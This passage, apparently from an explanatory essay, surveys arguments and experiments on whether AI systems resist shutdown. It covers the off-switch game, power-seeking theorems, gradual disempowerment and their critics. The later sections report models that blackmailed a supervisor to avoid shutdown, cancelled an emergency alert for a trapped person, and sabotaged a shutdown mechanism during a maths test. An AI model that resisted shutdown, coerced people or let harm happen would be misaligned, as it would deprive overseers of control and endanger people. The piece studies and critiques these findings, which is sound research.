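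LeCun and Zador have a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings ambition with it, but not to the claim that a fixed aim can give a system a reason to resist being stopped. Their evolutionary argument is also weaker for language models than for a robot built from scratch, since these models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who did evolve and who often write about wanting to live. A model might reproduce that attitude without calculating that survival would serve its aim. The M-5 got its habits of thought from Daystrom in a similar way.

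### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to do as well as possible for a human but is unsure how much she would value a particular action. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

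Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she reliably knows what is good for her, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving her able to switch it off.

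Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the human always chooses what is better for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Her decision gives the robot information it lacks, and free information cannot make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

The result depends on her choice being related to the action's value. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice and would never do better by waiting for it than by choosing for itself.

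People also make mistakes. Suppose a robot is certain that an action is worth +10, but the human wrongly stops it one time in five. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, while acting at once is worth 10, so the robot gains 2 by disabling the switch, even though its only goal is to benefit her. This table adds an intermediate case, a robot that is 90 per cent sure, and assumes that the human makes the wrong decision one time in five, whether the action would help or harm her.

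| What the robot believes | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a reliable human | Wait for a human who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes for it to stop waiting. The robot that is only 60 per cent sure waits even for the fallible human, and would keep waiting until she erred in about 43 per cent of cases. The robot that is 90 per cent sure stops waiting once her error rate exceeds about 18 per cent.

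Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error more realistically. Their human mostly gets important decisions right and makes mistakes when little is at stake. In their formula, the probability that she allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>), where a larger β means more erratic choices. With β at 10, she would wrongly stop the +10 action about 27 per cent of the time but allow the −20 action only about 12 per cent of the time. In general, the robot still has most reason to defer when it is unsure and she is competent.

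Ignoring an off switch is not always bad. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, for example, should not give the child a big red button to stop it. But a machine with a mistaken but confident view of what people want would disregard adults in the same way. HAL, which blames every discrepancy on human error, is much like the robot that is certain its action is worth +10.

Developers can't solve this by making a machine as unsure as possible about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a later study of the same model, describes how a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging because people want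 advanced systems to handle complicated decisions.

In this simple version, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it had other sources, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. The model also assumes that the robot's purpose is to serve the human. It shows that such a robot may still resist her, and how to make resistance less likely, but it is much less useful when the robot's underlying purpose is wrong.

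### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The game has one robot and one decision, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to show in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that the incentive to stay on is much more general. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states. Each state carries a reward, and the action the agent chooses there determines the chance of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

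A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can take one of two paths. One leads to "off", where it stays forever. The other leads to a junction, where it can choose one of three final states, A, B or C, and stay there. The agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only the final state matters.

The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. In six of them, "off" gets the highest reward, so the best policy is to shut down. In the other 18, A, B or C gets it, so the best policy is to keep running. Even without assuming that the agent likes to exist, it avoids "off" in three-quarters of the cases because "off" is only one of four possible endings. The imbalance is much larger in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can still reach thousands of final situations and a dead one can reach only "game over".

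Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent can expect from there, across many possible reward functions. Power at state s is (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)], where R(s) is the reward at s, V\*(s) is the total an optimal agent can collect from s onwards, γ is the weight it gives to each step relative to the one before, and E is the average over reward functions. R(s) is subtracted because the agent is already at s and cannot change that reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The power of "off" is then 1/2, the average of one such number, because the agent can only stay there. A junction where the agent can choose among three final states has power 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

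"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that when one choice leaves open every option that another does and more, the first tends to be optimal for most reward functions and to give the agent more power. "Most" means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the wider choice as the narrower one. The proof requires certain symmetries in the layout of the states, and many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have them. In those environments, policies that are optimal for long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

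Even in this model, the option that gives more power is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues construct a case where one path leads to three destinations and another leads more directly to two of them. The first path gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, and the more direct path is better for the rest.

### From the theorem to a trained model

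The theorem covers optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. Trained models are rarely optimal at anything complicated and observe only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also had no formal account of when an agent that gains power would take it from others, which is what the danger to people depends on.

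Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the mathematics beyond optimal policies to several other ways of making decisions, including random choice and choice informed by learning. They did this partly because trained agents may fall far short of maximising their reward. But somebody still has to show that a particular trained model makes decisions in one of the ways they studied.

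The reward used in training is also different from the aim of the finished system. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, the training process uses reward as a signal to adjust a model, and the model may end up pursuing something else, or nothing that deserves to be called an aim. Thorstad (2024) argues similarly in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that a system that gets high reward in training may have far more elaborate internal workings than the simple agents in the theorem, so what is true of those agents may not be true of it.

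Counting reward functions is also an odd way to predict what engineers will do. Very few arrangements of bricks make a house, but builders don't choose arrangements at random. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the designers and shows at most that they must use some judgement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but that is a separate claim from the theorem, which assumes nothing about how hard it is to choose a good reward.

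An earlier formal model has a similar weakness. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) divided a universe into regions and gave an agent preferences about the state of each. They proved that the agent will strip resources from a region it is indifferent to whenever it can gain by using them elsewhere, and will do the same to a region it cares about if the gain is large enough. Thorstad finds this true but unsurprising, and gives the example that he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He adds that somebody has to set how much weight the agent gives to the region where humans live, and that designers could make it large, in which case resources would flow towards people. His answer also rests on an assumption, because although that weight is easy to set in a model with one number per region, nobody yet knows how to set its equivalent in a large neural network.

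### Useful is not the same as likely

In his own statement of the argument, Bostrom first claims that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, then infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow accepts much of the first claim but denies that the second follows. Being a billionaire might help him achieve more of his ends, but he won't try to become one because he would rather have the time. An AI whose only goal was to fetch someone a carton of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology on the way. In the coffee example, if disabling the person caused a delay that lowered the value of the outcome by 0.02, interfering would be worth 0.98 and leaving the person alone 0.99, so the robot would not interfere.

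Gallow then tests the second claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires as a function that gives every possible world a number. He picks the function at random and asks whether Sia, given n options, has a better than 1 in n chance of choosing any particular kind. He finds three such tendencies: towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, acquiring resources or improving her own intelligence.

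This seems to contradict Turner and colleagues, who found that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Much of the difference seems to come from how each model treats the world after the agent stops. Turner and colleagues typically treat "off" as a single state with a single reward, whereas Gallow's Sia can care about what happens after she is gone, and the worlds without her can be as varied as the worlds with her. An agent that wants coffee on the table has little reason to avoid shutdown if someone else is about to bring it. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a system's aim can be achieved without that system. Turner and colleagues' model would better fit an AI running a long project that nobody else could finish.

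Philosophers still dispute whether a capable system would resist being stopped. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that they will, but doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's aims one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of attaining near-absolute power, which are the agents people would most need to predict. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is correct, a rational system need not resist people who want to retrain it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the argument is incomplete until someone explains what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

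Thorstad's 2026 paper separates three claims that people often run together. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many agents are likely to pursue it. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue it so far that their success would permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Thorstad compares power to money, which would help with many of his goals. He is glad of his salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks that the case for catastrophe needs the strongest claim and that nobody has established it.

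The M-5 behaves roughly as Thorstad's account would suggest, because its rule against murder eventually outweighs its own survival. But by then it has killed hundreds of people. A system may hold the right values and still apply them too late, or fail to notice that they apply.

Another possible reply to Thorstad is that his strongest claim is about a wide range of agents, while the argument he is criticising, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, says only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact. If one very capable system could do enough damage, the good behaviour of most others would be little comfort. A defender of Carlsmith would still have to give a reason to expect even one such system, and the general argument about useful means doesn't supply that reason without some knowledge of how developers train and deploy their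 systems.

The second assumption requires much less than catastrophe, because the starship scenario needs only a single machine that judges resistance worthwhile on one occasion. Thorstad accepts that some of the theorems support a tendency to avoid shutdown in the agents they describe. He objects mainly to the inference from that tendency to the disempowerment of humanity. Theory makes it plausible that a system which plans ahead, is confident of its aim and can easily block the off switch would sometimes do so, but it doesn't establish how often real systems meet those conditions.

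### Agents that do not mind stopping

If an agent resists shutdown because of its preferences, engineers might be able to prevent this by changing those preferences. Soares and three colleagues tried this in 2015 by adding a term to an agent's goals that would make it accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could do was make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. This indifference is a fragile safeguard because even a slight advantage to either option would determine which one the agent chose.

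The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents whose preferences meet a few seemingly reasonable conditions will often try either to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button or to get them to press it. One of those conditions is that the agent can rank all its options. To avoid this problem, Thornley proposes dropping that condition. The agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths.

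A factory robot might prefer making six parts to making five if it will stop at noon, and twelve to ten if it will stop at five o'clock, but have no preference between making five parts by noon and ten by five o'clock. It might still have none if the noon option rose to six parts. If it had been indifferent between the original options, the extra part would have made it prefer the noon one. People can lack a preference in the same way. Someone who cannot choose between a career in law and one in music will probably not decide for the sake of an extra £100 a year. Thornley argues that a robot like this would work well for however long it ran and would not give up anything to change when people switched it off.

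Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds. They reduced the reward each time an agent repeated a run of the same length, so it learned to vary when it stopped while still collecting what it could before then. A large language model would start such training with habits already learned from human writing. Thornley's proof would apply to it only if the training replaced those habits with the right preferences, and developers would have to check that by experiment.

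## Losing control without a revolt

People could still lose control to an AI agent that did not resist being switched off. To keep control, they would have to notice a reason to switch it off and be able to do without it, which are the third and seventh of the seven assumptions. Some researchers argue that both assumptions could fail even if no system ever rebels, because people would hand over one task after another until they had little influence left.

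"The Ultimate Computer" first touches on this danger through Kirk's fear of being replaced. He has no good grounds for switching the M-5 off, since it does the job better than he does. The danger then turns violent, and once the M-5 starts killing people, neither Kirk nor the audience has to decide what a captain should do about a computer that does the job better.

### Getting what people can measure

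Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubts that the catastrophe will be a malicious system surprising its makers. He starts instead from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no such quick measure of success. Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of goal because it can try a huge number of strategies.

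Institutions would therefore become very good at hitting targets that only stand in for what people want. Christiano expects police forces to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their failures. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People would spot such problems and choose better targets for a while, but that job would also eventually become too complicated for human reasoning.

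This directly challenges the third assumption. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Many people would really be getting richer, and well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether the purposes AI systems served were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Some states might try to slow AI down, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily.

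The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to the starship scenario. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and these would make themselves useful until a war or natural disaster left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. Christiano admits he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. The first half assumes less about machines, since none of them has to plot against anybody, but more about society, since voters, courts and journalists would all have to fail to correct the targets. He offers no data to show that they would.

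### How a handover costs people leverage

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed a broader version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that when AI can do jobs more cheaply or better than people, institutions that use it depend less on people, so people have less leverage over those institutions. For example, workers gain little by threatening to strike if their employer no longer needs staff. Institutions choose freely to hand each job to AI, and most of these choices look sensible on their own.

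In an invented example, two insurers use an AI system that settles claims at a cost of £1 each. One also pays a person £9 to review each decision, and the reviewer catches every mistake. An uncaught mistake costs the insurer £400 and the claimant another £600. Customers compare prices but cannot see either firm's error rate.

| The AI's error rate | Cost per claim with human review | Cost to the insurer without review | Cost to insurer and claimant together without review |
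|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £10 | £13 | £31 |
| 1% | £10 | £5 | £11 |
| 0.5% | £10 | £3 | £6 |

When the AI gets 3 per cent of claims wrong, review pays for itself. At 1 per cent, an insurer that keeps review has twice the costs of one that doesn't, so it must drop review or lose its customers. Yet once claimants' losses are included, the benefit of review still exceeds its cost by £1 a claim. At 0.5 per cent, insurers and claimants taken together are better off without review, so not every handover to AI is a mistake.

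Reviewers may also get worse at their work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the mental skills people need to oversee them. If the reviewers caught only half of the mistakes at an error rate of 1 per cent, the careful insurer's costs would rise to £12 a claim, and it would have even less reason to keep them. After ten years without reviewers, it might have nobody left who knew how to judge a claim, which is a small-scale failure of the seventh assumption. Mitchell and her co-authors don't regard this loss of skill as inevitable, and want developers to design agents, and organisations to arrange work, so that overseers keep exercising their own judgement.

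### The economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to three parts of society, including the economy and the state. In the economy, AI replaces human labour and then takes over economic decisions. According to Jedlička's summary of their account in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI could also produce an efficient state bureaucracy that gives citizens no democratic say. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work also has less reason to look after them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end point at which people keep their votes and formal authority, but actual power lies with automated processes that operate regardless of human participation.

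AI systems would produce much of what people read and watch, and might exploit their psychological weaknesses. Until now, a society could not survive for long if its beliefs stopped people from working and feeding themselves. If machines did the work, a culture could become much more harmful to human interests without collapsing.

Losses in one area make it harder to repair losses in another. People who lost their wages would normally turn to the state for help, but a state that did not need them would be under less pressure to provide it. They could still protest, but they would be forming their opinions from material produced by AI systems, often on behalf of organisations that gain from automation. If they lived on dividends or benefits instead of wages, they would rely on the state to protect their property or collect the taxes that fund the benefits, just as their influence over it was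 weakening.

### Why removing one leader would not help

If the insurer's shareholders dismissed the chief executive who abolished human review, the next one would face the same low-cost rival. A minister who governed without AI advice might soon look incompetent beside colleagues who used it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. Much of the remedy would be to manage how AI enters society and make sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

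Christiano imagines a later stage at which leaders have authority in name only. Military commanders give an order that nobody carries out, and any response they try depends on the same automated institutions. A crew that deposed such a commander would take over the title but still be unable to stop anything.

Changing the rules is more promising than changing the leader. A law requiring every insurer to review its decisions would remove the penalty for being careful, at least until customers could buy from insurers abroad. So although the argument shows why a mutiny would be useless, it doesn't show that parliaments and regulators would be useless too.

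### The checkpoints argument

Many people find it hard to believe that nobody would step in. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this objection from popular media and call it the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. It concerns a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. To be in danger from one, people would have to do most or all of the following:

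- build it
- give up control of the resources it needs
- automate the entire economy
- let it have access to weapons of mass destruction
- fail to switch it off once it became a threat

Each of these is an opportunity to intervene, so according to this argument, people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues point out that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its energy and computer chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which the researchers consider a long way off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. His question depends on the third and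 seventh assumptions. Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 Schmidt was himself describing AI as an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that human decisions matter, but they doubt that people could still intervene effectively once a superintelligence exists. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and leave copies of itself in many places. They see more hope in the decision whether to build it. But competing developers would all have to hold back, and people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, even though new models have often surprised their own developers.

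The case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining the machine as better than people at all planning, since such a machine will defeat any plan people make. But one of the points applies to much less capable systems. Once power grids and financial networks depend on an AI system, switching it off could cause widespread disruption, even if it doesn't resist.

Gradual disempowerment raises a different problem for the argument, because a chance to intervene is not much use to people who don't know they have it. Thousands of firms make choices like the insurer's, which together automate the economy without anyone deciding to do so, and no single choice is obviously the one to refuse.

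The dispute over checkpoints is partly about time. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind podcast guests' opinions. It compared LeCun, who expects gradual development to leave time for countermeasures, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed on what current systems could do, but they disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Gradual disempowerment fits neither position neatly, because it would leave time for countermeasures but might be irreversible by the time people agreed they were needed.

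### Who would lose power, and whether they would be warned

The most detailed case against the theory is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes posted online in August 2025. The critic accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems were truthful and did what their users wanted, political and company leaders could ask where their policies were leading and would learn of the danger to their own positions. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so they could probably reach an agreement. Governments could also regulate the companies and tax any income that went to AI systems. If those systems earned no wages, all income would go to the people who owned them.

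On this view, a small group of owners and officials would probably become very powerful. The critic guesses that a world where developers solve the technical problem of alignment but all humans still lose power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Rule by a few people could be terrible for everyone else, but it would not be loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because those few would still be in control.

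Kulveit replied that AI systems working for a government would probably serve the institution rather than the person who nominally runs it. He compared that person to the British king, who has almost no say in how officials collect taxes in his name or what they spend. Another participant objected that kings had not lost their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The comparison shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power attached to it, but it doesn't show that a ruler could lose that power without noticing.

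The critic also tried to make the best case for the other side. Companies might stop offering truthful assistants on some subjects because customers preferred flattery, and governments might want systems that justified their rivalry with other states. The critic found this case more convincing than expected but still didn't consider it a major risk. Even a truthful warning might come too late to help much. A leader who learned that the country could not feed itself without its automated systems would have to keep them running while people relearned how to manage without them.

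People can hand over a decision without losing power. The critic thinks well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people do, and that refusing to rely on it could be a grave mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's actual use of language models, likewise distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Someone who follows a system's advice becomes disempowered if, for example, it gives them a distorted picture of reality or leads them to judgements that don't reflect their own values.

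A system can serve its user well and still leave someone else worse off. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one user in a grid world with a bystander present. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and serve its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96 per cent of the generated settings. When it tried to increase the user's power to act, the bystander lost power in 27 per cent. A grid simulation provides little evidence of how often this would happen in an economy, but it gives some support to the critic's view that the important question is who loses power to whom.

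Jedlička objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects events to differ between countries, with the European Union perhaps better placed than the United States to protect people who lose their jobs. His examples of resistance make it hard to believe that whole societies would gradually lose power without a fight, but they are weaker evidence that the fight would succeed. The Luddites' direct effect was short-lived and, by Jedlička's own account, present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

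He also thinks AI could divide a society into hostile camps. People whose jobs and businesses depended on AI would defend it, while those who had lost work or autonomy because of it would organise against them. If so, there might be no majority willing to switch the systems off, even if everyone could see the danger.

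## Experiments with models facing replacement or shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in staged situations where someone is about to replace them or switch them off, to find out how often they resist. These experiments are relevant to the first two of the seven assumptions, that the machine has a separate aim and that it resists being stopped.

### The blackmail test

The best-known experiment first appeared in the system card, or report on safety tests, that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models in 2025. The model had access to a fictional company's emails. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, it could infer from them that a supervisor meant to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation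 Tendencies* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this in about 84 per cent of runs.

In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment*, of 16 models from several developers. Anthropic emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models, as Willison notes in a blog post of the same title. The highest blackmail rate was 96 per cent (cited in Cooper and Velásquez, *Narration-of-Thought*, 2026).

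Many of the models wrote out their reasoning before they acted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, gives a typical example from a model instructed to serve American interests. The model wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to serve those interests, so it had to prevent this, and that the executive's affair gave it the best means of doing so. It added that someone might call this blackmail. Its reasoning is very close to the four-step argument for instrumental goals and doesn't mention fear or a wish to live.

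Such reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its decision. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that specialists dispute how a model's reasoning is connected to its decision. In one experiment it describes, models often changed their answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

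Lynch and colleagues also varied the scenario to find out what the blackmail depended on. In one version, they gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its replacement had the same goals but performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some doubted that the new system had the same priorities, while others asserted that self-preservation was critical or invented a rule that permitted it. Lynch and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up, but they suspected a combination. A reader quotes this part of the study in the discussion under *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), which examines a different shutdown experiment.

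This version is the most relevant to the first assumption. A model that blackmails someone to finish its assigned work shares its operators' aim, and they would object only to its methods. That explanation doesn't fit when the operators have assigned no particular goal and the replacement would do the same work better, although the model may still have misjudged what the company wanted.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that cover up crimes, describes the most extreme scenario, in which a chief technology officer is trapped in a room where the oxygen and the temperature are falling. The model could stop an emergency alert from going out. News Ghana reports that models cancelled the alert in about 60 per cent of runs on average, and that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 94 per cent. Lynch and colleagues themselves called the scenario "highly improbable". The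 result suggests that these models had no firm rule against letting a person die, at least in a fictional scenario. It is very weak evidence of how often anyone would be in danger, since few companies would let an email assistant cancel calls for help.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. In tests during 2025, according to News Ghana, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs.

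Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade published a larger study of 13 models in 2026. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems after the shutdown should have stopped it. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when the prompt did not tell them to allow a shutdown. When the prompt explicitly told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

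News Ghana also reports that Grok 4's resistance rose to 97 per cent when the researchers moved the instruction to the system prompt, where operators put the standing instructions that should carry the most authority. If the resistance had come only from a conflict between instructions, this move should have reduced it.

Thorstad doesn't find the high initial rates surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He accepts that the study gives some support to the claim that future systems will sometimes resist shutdown. He denies that it shows they will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and gives four reasons:

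- Nothing in the task could cause significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from Grok 4, one model out of 13.
- Still clearer instructions may remove the rest.

The first of these seems to me the most important, since a model might treat an interrupted maths test quite differently from a threat to human life. The third matters less, because one widely used model that ignores an order to stop would be a serious problem even if twelve others obeyed.

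### Whether the instructions were clear

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, rebuilt Palisade's experiment to investigate why models resisted shutdown. They began with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure than Palisade. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down, so a run in which the model first looked around its files counted as a failure. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

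| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with a shutdown request only after the work is complete | 100% |

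The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and on a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to do what the user had asked and could not tell which of two requests mattered more. They see this as evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and as poor evidence that a model has its own agenda. They add that the resistance might return if someone altered the environment. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well in their tests than the ones they wrote, which they take as a sign of how sensitive models are to wording. They did not test Grok 4, on which clear instructions had worked least well.

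Some commenters on the post were not fully persuaded. One thought the original warning was already clear enough, since someone taking a maths quiz who has agreed to hand over the pen if asked would not normally hide it. Another argued that a model that obeys an explicit order may still have noticed the advantages of staying on, but given the order more weight. This commenter expected such orders to work less well as training rewards longer and more ambitious tasks, because developers can't write one for every harmful shortcut a system might find useful.

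One of the post's authors replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, the operator can also put limits in the prompt, and a standing order to accept shutdown may be enough. No such order will be reliable if the model carries its own goal from one situation to another. The critic was less reassured, because a system that concludes anew in each task that staying on is useful will behave much like one that always wanted to stay on.

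The maths test is some evidence that the starship scenario's second assumption can hold without the first. The models that resisted seem to have been trying to finish the problems, as their users wanted, much as Russell's robot tries to fetch the coffee its owner wants. This kind of resistance is easier to correct than resistance that comes from a hidden aim, if the operator has foreseen the conflict between instructions and specified which one takes priority.

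### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues make a broader objection to experiments on "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that developers did not intend. They compare these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people were convinced that apes could learn language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

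The critics argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its findings in exaggerated language. They suspect that researchers who worry about powerful AI are prone to see the behavior they fear. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker on an odd-jobs website and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

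Summerfield and colleagues say that these criticisms don't all apply to every study. Lynch and colleagues reported rates across 16 models and changed one feature of the plot at a time, which gives much stronger evidence than an anecdote. However, their blackmail test resembles Nim's lessons in that the researchers made one response stand out. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge in their supplementary materials that the plot ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The rates therefore show what models do when researchers have closed off the alternatives, but not how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary office work.

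A Google DeepMind result from March 2026 supports this criticism. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the team traced earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without such language, which the team noted companies hardly ever use in practice. This is hard to reconcile with the version of the blackmail test in which most models made threats even without an explicit goal. The two teams may have used different models or scenarios, so neither result settles how much the wording matters in general.

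The maths test is open to a similar objection. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between them, yet a test that tells a model both to finish its work and to shut down has the same structure. The comparison is a useful warning against inferring motives from how a model handles conflicting instructions. But the content of the instructions also matters, because operators need a model to be consistent about stopping, even if they can tolerate inconsistency about desserts.

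### Playing a part

Another objection is that the models were acting. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster or an autocrat. The audience can't learn from such a role how the actor behaves at home. On this view, when a prompt describes an assistant facing replacement or shutdown, an executive having an affair and a deadline, the model is acting out the thriller that the prompt sets up.

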